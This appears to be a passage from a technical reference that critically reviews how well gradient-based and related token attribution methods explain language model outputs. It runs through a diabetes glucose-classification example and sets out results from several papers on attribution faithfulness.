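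When the two prompts differ only in the glucose reading, the instruction's estimated effect is zero at every layer, because it comes before the reading and its activations are identical in both prompts. The question and the assistant header come after the reading. Their embeddings are also identical, but their activations in deeper layers may differ because attention has brought them information about the glucose. A large effect at the assistant header would therefore show that the model uses glucose information stored there, not that the header's own text favours "HIGH".

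### When saturated attention hides an effect

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching misses important activations. One occurs when an attention head is saturated, meaning it gives almost all its attention to one position. Small changes to the match score then have almost no effect, but a large change can redirect the head entirely.

For example, suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the match score of the first exceeds that of the second by 10. The first position then gets a weight of 0.99995. In the reference prompt the difference is −2, which gives a weight of 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.0005, which is roughly 1,600 times too small. An instruction that puts nearly all of a head's attention on the glucose reading could produce this error.

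The second problem is cancellation. Suppose an activation raises the target by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 indirectly, through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate drops to 0.01 and the activation looks unimportant.

To handle saturated attention, the improved method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less computation than two forward passes. To handle cancellation, it repeats the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and averages the absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer and loses the sign, so the result no longer shows which answer an activation favours.

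In one test on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the first remedy produced most of the improvement for attention components. Kramár and colleagues still treat the estimates as a shortlist and confirm the highest-ranked activations by replacing them. Their experiments ranked internal components, so they do not show how accurately the method would rank the tokens of a long chat prompt.

### Which choices to report

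Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods such as LIME that sample them
- the conservation rule, for methods such as relevance propagation that pass a fixed quantity backwards.

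They argue that when two methods disagree, we learn something about the model only if the methods share these choices. For instance, the instruction in u × c scores 6 with gradient times input and 0 with integrated gradients from (2, 0). This difference comes from the baselines and gives no new information about the model.

Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on a baseline a fault only if researchers fail to state the baseline or present their scores as the only correct ones. That is reasonable when the choice is between two real patients. But stating a baseline does not always make it suitable, because a model's response to an input such as a vector of zeros may be meaningless.

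They propose a ten-item reporting checklist. Six of the items are especially relevant to prompts, and the table applies them to the running example.

| Item | What to report for the diabetes prompt |
|---|---|
| model and output | the model version, the exact prompt including its template, and the target |
| features and display | whether scores are for tokens, words or sentences, and whether they are signed, absolute or rescaled |
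| baseline | what replaces each token, and which tokens stay the same |
| meaning of absence | one fixed replacement or an average over several |
| path | the route from the baseline and the number of points |
| approximation | the gap between the total score and the change in the target, plus random seeds if the method samples |

The checklist's other four items cover the method's mathematical guarantees, sanity checks, tests of faithfulness and known failures. Sarpong and Commey describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, and they did not design their checklist specifically for chat prompts. The third item matters most for instructions, because a score of zero means something different when the baseline contains the same instruction.

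## Whether the scores predict what happens when tokens are changed

A large score on "Answer HIGH or LOW" is useful to a developer only if it helps predict what the model will do when the instruction changes. Researchers test this by building prompts whose important tokens they know in advance, or by removing high-scoring tokens and measuring how much the output changes.

Bastings and colleagues took the first route with their planted tokens. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) tested gradient methods on texts in which human annotators had marked the words that determine a later word's grammatical form or what it refers to. The scores went wrong in several ways, and Ding and Koehn advised researchers to validate them before drawing conclusions. Neither study covered chat models or long prompts with instructions.

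### A message hidden in irrelevant text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, extended the idea to long prompts. Each of their prompts has four parts:

- a system prompt that tells the model to answer briefly and use only the supplied document
- a long passage of unrelated text
- a short message hidden in that passage, for example that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"
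- a question at the end that asks for the password.

After checking that the model answered correctly, the researchers scored every token of the prompt with "Yin" as the target. They then calculated

hit ratio = scores of the system prompt, hidden message and question ÷ scores of all tokens

The table shows the hit ratio, which is the share of attribution that goes to the three parts of the prompt the researchers consider relevant. The results are for LLaMA-2-7B at four prompt lengths, averaged over different positions of the message. TokenSHAP estimates each token's average effect over many combinations of tokens, AtMan weakens the attention to a token and measures the result, and TDD uses the model's distributions over tokens. AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head. The last row is the researchers' own method.

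| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal score for every token | 7.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| gradient norm | 11.5% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| gradient times input | 12.2% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| TDD | 15.6% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
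| attention-bias optimisation | 41.8% | 31.7% | 25.5% | 18.8% |

With prompts of 4,000 tokens, gradient times input gave the relevant parts slightly less of the total score than they would get if every token had the same score. On two newer models with prompts of 10,000 tokens, it gave them about twice that equal share, which was still under 2% of the total. No established method gave them more than 6% on those longer prompts.

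Zhang and colleagues report that the misplaced scores concentrate on frequent function words such as "the" and "of" and at sentence and paragraph breaks. They conclude that existing methods treat the structure of attention as causal contribution. Their supporting heatmap comes from AT2, which computes its scores from attention weights, so it is weak evidence that gradient scores concentrate on the same words, or do so for the same reason.

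### What the hit ratio rewards

The test counts attribution to the system prompt and the question as correct. A method that put its entire score on "You are a helpful AI chat bot" would have a hit ratio of 100%, more than twice the best result in the table. The test can therefore detect when a method gives too much score to unrelated text, but not when it gives too much to an instruction.

The design also assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Without 3,900 tokens of competing text, the model would probably give "Yin" a higher probability, so each unrelated token may have a tiny effect, and thousands of tiny effects add up. The design assumes that the system prompt matters too, but the model might well answer "Yin" without it. Running each prompt without the unrelated text, and again without the system prompt, would check both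 assumptions.

Length complicates the comparison further. The three relevant parts come to about 75 tokens, which is 7.5% of a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.9% of a 4,000-token prompt. The hit ratio of equal scoring falls by three quarters although nothing about the method has changed. Dividing each hit ratio by that of equal scoring removes this effect:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
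|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient norm | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| gradient times input | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| AT2 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| attention-bias optimisation | 5.6 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

AT2 does better by this measure at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. Much of the apparent drop in its performance therefore comes from prompt length alone. The gradient methods remain weak, giving the relevant parts at best about twice the share they would get from an equal split.

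A ranking can be good even when the hit ratio is low. If each of the 75 relevant tokens scores 2 and each of the 3,925 unrelated tokens scores 1, the hit ratio is only 3.7%, but every relevant token ranks above every unrelated one.

This may explain why gradient scores look much better in another of the paper's experiments. The researchers removed tokens from long question-answering prompts, lowest-scoring first, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The table shows Qwen3 14B's accuracy.

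| Method | 50% of tokens removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal score for every token | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| gradient times input | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| attention-bias optimisation | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

When gradient scores guide the deletion, half the prompt can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy was only about 80% when 10% of the tokens were missing. An analyst can evidently learn something from these scores about which tokens are safe to delete, even if the shares in a heatmap are misleading. The results are not broken down by type of token, so part of the advantage may come from keeping the question intact rather than from finding the right facts.

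### Learning an attention bias for each token

The researchers' own method grew out of an experiment with contradictory messages. They hid three passwords in one prompt, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and the model preferred the first. They then added a constant, or bias, to the match scores of the tokens in the second message, which makes every attention head attend to those tokens more. As the bias grew, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model switched its answer.

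Attention-bias optimisation turns this into an attribution method. Each prompt token *i* gets one bias αᵢ, which all heads and layers share. An optimiser adjusts the biases to minimise

−log P(target | prompt with biases) + λ × (sum of σ(αᵢ) over all tokens)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term favours biases that make the target more likely, and the second keeps most biases low. The learned biases are the scores. In the password test, this approach beat the next best method by about 8 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt length.

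A learned bias measures whether more attention to a token would make the target more likely, which can differ from whether the model's current answer depends on that token. One of the paper's examples is a maths problem in which a quarter of the "remaining" students choose jazz. The model fails to use "remaining" and answers 55%, but gives the correct 60% when the researchers add a bias to that word. For the target "60%", "remaining" could get a large score because the model wasn't using it. The researchers corrected 45 of 50 such misreadings this way. They chose the words by hand, so the result confirms that attention biases can change answers but doesn't test whether the method can find the right words.

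In a more direct test, they used each method to find the most important token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts and replaced it with the word "negative". The share of negative continuations rose from 53.6% to 89.7% with attention-bias optimisation, 80.2% with TokenSHAP and 69.3% with AT2. The test did not include gradient methods. It also had no control in which "negative" replaced a random token, and adding that word anywhere in a short prompt might make the continuation more negative.

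The method also needs a separate optimisation for every example, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores vary between runs.

### Correcting for the number of tokens kept

Removal tests have a bias of their own, which affects some of the comparisons between attribution methods described earlier. The damage test that Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent deletes tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. It comes in two versions:

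- In the sufficiency test, a token with a score of 0.9 stays in the prompt with a probability of 90%. The output should remain close to the original.
- In the comprehensiveness test, the same token disappears with a probability of 90%. The output should change a great deal.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that methods with higher average scores keep more tokens in the first test and remove more in the second, which improves their results on both. Suppose one method gives every token of the 60-token running prompt a score of 0.5, which doesn't distinguish the tokens that matter from those that don't. The sufficiency test then keeps 30 tokens on average. If another method gives "148" a score of 1 and every other token 0.05, the test keeps only about four. The uninformative method may well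 get the better result, because the test keeps half of the prompt.

The problem shows up in practice. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores beat every established method in the original sufficiency test:

| Method | Average number of tokens kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

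Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method. It takes the gradient of the target logit with respect to each attention head's output, multiplies it by the vectors that the head reads, weights the result by how well each token matches the current position, and keeps only positive values.

To make the comparison fair, they raise all of a method's scores to whatever power brings their average to a set value. Squaring scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, for instance, gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04. This keeps the order the same but lowers the expected number of kept tokens from 1.4 to 0.84. They repeat the test for averages from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve. The table shows the mean area over five datasets, and higher is better.

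| Method | Sufficiency, Llama 8B | Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | Sufficiency, Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random scores | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| gradient times input | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
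| Grad-ELLM | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

On sufficiency, gradient times input is now among the top three of nine methods for both smaller models, and it clearly beats random scores on all three models. Integrated gradients is close behind. On comprehensiveness, the two methods beat random scores only on the smaller Llama. They do no better than random scores on Mistral and slightly worse than random on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

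Even the result for the smaller Llama depends heavily on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values run from about 1.6 to 2.4, while all values on the other datasets are below 0.9. Without that dataset, gradient times input averages 0.55, against 0.50 for random scores. Grad-ELLM also averages 0.55 and loses its lead to the last layer's attention weights, which average 0.57. The researchers also tried several numbers of layers for Grad-ELLM and kept the best one for each dataset and model, which gave it an advantage.

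ReAGent had beaten the gradient methods by a wide margin in Zhao and Shan's experiments, but here it came second to last on sufficiency for both smaller models. The correction may not be the only reason, because Huang and Chan stopped ReAGent after at most 32 steps to save time, and it had needed more than 100 on average in the original study.

Huang and Chan plot the whole curve for film-review sentences, where most methods beat random scores only when more than half the tokens remained. They suggest that either the highest-ranked tokens are in the wrong order or the model needs much of the context to do the task at all. The second explanation is plausible because the system message tells the model to answer with a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". If the test destroys most of that instruction, the model may stop using the format, even if many telling words of the review remain. Huang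 and Chan also added the assistant header, which consists of template tokens, to the end of Llama's prompts because the model might otherwise not answer in the expected form.

They also ran the tests with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original prompt. Gradient times input then beat random scores on both measures for both smaller models, although its lead in comprehensiveness on Mistral was tiny (0.61 against 0.60). Freezing the weights stops the model from redirecting its attention after losing a token, but it also removes the effect of an instruction that works by directing attention to the glucose reading. A good result is therefore weak evidence about whether a score captures that kind of influence.

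### Gradient norms with a different target

*Jacobian Scopes* has more favourable results for gradients. Its three methods all use the L2 gradient norm and differ only in the target. Let y be the vector from which the model calculates its logits, and let v be a direction in the same space. The score of token *i* is

influence of token *i* = L2 norm of the gradient of v · y with respect to xᵢ

For the Semantic Scope, v is the output vector of a chosen word, so v · y is that word's logit and the score is the ordinary gradient norm. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole distribution over next tokens. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of y, so its target is the length of y. A longer y spreads the logits further apart, which raises the probability of the most likely token.

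Liu and colleagues tested these methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 story passages whose last word the model had to predict, and 1,000 German sentences with English translations. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the falls in the correct word's log-probability into one number. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, a Scope did significantly better than the best established method. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other, translation with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

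That count slightly overstates the new methods' advantage. For each combination, the researchers compared the best of three Scopes with the better of two established methods, and they picked both using the same results. The margins are also small. On the story passages with Llama 3.2 1B, the fall was 1.32 for the Fisher Scope, 1.28 for the method the paper calls Input × Gradient, and 0.26 for random tokens. All the gradient methods found influential tokens, and the differences between them matter much less than their shared advantage over random tokens.

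Input × Gradient here means the L2 norm of the elementwise product, so the experiment does not test the signed dot product that this reference calls gradient times input. With the same target, the plain gradient norm beat Input × Gradient in 6 of the 12 combinations and lost in the other 6. The Fisher Scope beat it in all 12. The improvement therefore comes from changing the target. This is surprising because the Fisher Scope is computed without information about which word the test will measure.

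Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on. The distinction between F and q offers another possible explanation. A missing token can lower the log-probability of the correct word either by making a rival word more likely or by leaving the model unable to continue sensibly. A method could therefore do well on this test by finding tokens whose absence disrupts the output in general, without finding those that make one plausible answer more likely than another. Measuring the log-odds between the correct word and a rival would separate the two explanations.

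The way the researchers removed tokens mattered as well. When they used padding tokens instead of zero vectors, the Scopes again came first or tied for first in every combination. But on the story passages with Gemma 3 1B, the Fisher Scope's lead nearly vanished:

| Replacement | Random tokens | Input × Gradient | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero vector | 0.42 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| padding token | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

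The scores were identical in both rows, so whether they look faithful depends on what the analyst puts in a token's place.

Neither dataset contains instructions, apart from the labels "German:" and "English:". The paper includes one heatmap for a system prompt, where the logit of "truthful" depends most on the word "deceive" in the instruction, and the logit of "nice" depends most on "argue". These links are plausible, but the benchmark did not cover prompts of this kind.

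### Prompt tokens that act through generated text

In a longer answer, a prompt token can also influence a word indirectly, through text the model has already written. Suppose the model first writes that the glucose level is elevated and then answers "HIGH". The final word may depend mainly on the model's own sentence, which in turn depends on "148". In that case, scoring the prompt tokens for "HIGH" while treating the earlier sentence as given would miss most of the influence of "148".

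Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE to include these indirect effects. It works as follows:

1. Use any attribution method to score all earlier tokens, in both the prompt and the answer, for each generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.
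3. Pass the share that belongs to a generated token back to the tokens that influenced it, and continue until everything has reached the prompt.

If the matrix A holds the rescaled scores, the total influence along all paths is A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

In an invented example, 0.8 of the influence on the model's sentence about glucose comes from "148" and 0.2 from the instruction. Of the influence on the answer "HIGH", 0.7 comes from that sentence, 0.1 directly from "148" and 0.2 directly from the instruction.

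| Prompt token | Direct influence on "HIGH" | Influence through the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "148" | 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.66 |
| instruction | 0.20 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.34 |

The instruction has twice as much direct influence as "148", but "148" has more influence once the indirect route is counted. An instruction can thus look dominant in a long answer because the facts have already had their effect in the model's earlier sentences. An instruction can also look less important than it is. For example, an instruction to reason step by step may affect the answer almost entirely through the reasoning it produces.

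Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on whole sentences with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They combined it with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients but not gradient times input. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured how many of the original sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved this figure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For integrated gradients, however, the average gain was only about 4%, with improvements on two models and slight losses on the other two. The figure is also higher when attribution is spread evenly over the original sentences, though some facts in a maths problem may well matter more than others.

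In their other test, the researchers removed sentences in order of score and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons across three datasets. For integrated gradients with Llama 3 8B on questions that need several steps, the area under the probability curve fell from 0.474 to 0.412 (lower is better). This is good evidence that explanations of long answers should include indirect influence.

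CAGE loses some information that matters for instructions. It sets negative scores to zero, which erases the influence of a prohibition on the word it makes less likely. It also rescales the scores to add up to 1, so the totals cannot show whether the original method satisfied conservation. Walker and Ewetz defend both steps, arguing that negative values cancel or grow unstable as they pass through the graph, and they report that the explanations became less faithful without them.

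*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) measured how soon the generated text starts to matter when Qwen3 4B answers trivia questions. It scored learned internal features by multiplying each feature's activity by its gradient, then compared the total for positions in the question with the total for positions in the text the model had already generated. At first, most of the combined total came from the question. The two totals were equal by about the 25th generated token, and by the 30th the generated text accounted for 55% and the question for 45%.

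The lengths of the question and the model's output explain some of this shift. One of the questions has only ten words. If a question has 15 tokens, a 45% share averages 3% per token, compared with 1.9% per token for the 29 tokens the model has already written. The crossover would probably come later with a prompt of several hundred tokens. The prompts also contained no instructions, and a format instruction might keep its influence longer than a question does.

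The question also continued to matter. When Cho and colleagues scored only the question's features, the total at the 31st position was still more than half its peak. They then altered the ten highest-scoring features to test whether the scores predicted the effects of such changes. Doubling features with positive scores and switching off those with negative scores raised the logits of the answer's tokens by 0.23 on average, and doing the reverse lowered them by 0.09. Altering ten random features had a less consistent effect. The experiment compared gradient scores with the results of an intervention, but it changed internal features rather than words in a prompt.

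### The missing test for instruction tokens

Most of these experiments suggest that tokens with high gradient scores tend to matter more than random tokens. They do not show that the scores of an instruction and a fact are comparable, because none of them measured the effect of changing an instruction separately.

| Experiment | Instructions in the prompts | How the results treat them |
|---|---|---|
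| hidden message | system prompt and question | any score on them counts as correct |
| corrected removal tests | a system message asking for a one-word answer, in three of five datasets | combined with all other tokens |
| *Jacobian Scopes* | none in the two test datasets | no result |
| CAGE | a question or a request to list facts | combined with the other sentences |

A method could rank facts correctly among themselves, and instructions likewise, yet exaggerate the effect of every instruction relative to the facts. Suppose a fact and an instruction both score 3, but replacing the fact changes the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW" by 1.0, while replacing the instruction changes them by only 0.1. Someone comparing the two in a heatmap would overestimate the instruction's relative effect by a factor of ten, yet the average result of a test that pools all the tokens could still be good.

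The experiment that would settle this is not complicated:

1. Collect several hundred chat prompts that have two permitted answers and vary in both their instructions and their facts.
2. Calculate gradient scores for the template, the instruction, the question and one decisive fact, first with the log-probability of the chosen answer as the target and then with the log-odds.
3. Delete, reword and reverse the instruction, the question and the fact in turn, and replace each with a neutral sentence of similar length. For the template, delete one marker.
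4. After every edit, record the probability that the model uses a permitted answer and the log-odds between the two answers.
5. Compare the scores with the measured effects, separately for each type of token and each kind of edit.

If scores on instructions predicted only the change in format, analysts could still use them to debug formatting but would need another method to explain a diagnosis. If they predicted the change in log-odds as accurately as scores on facts do, analysts would have much less reason to filter them out. Testing 500 prompts and their edited versions takes 7,000 model runs, about a ninth of the number required to train AT2.
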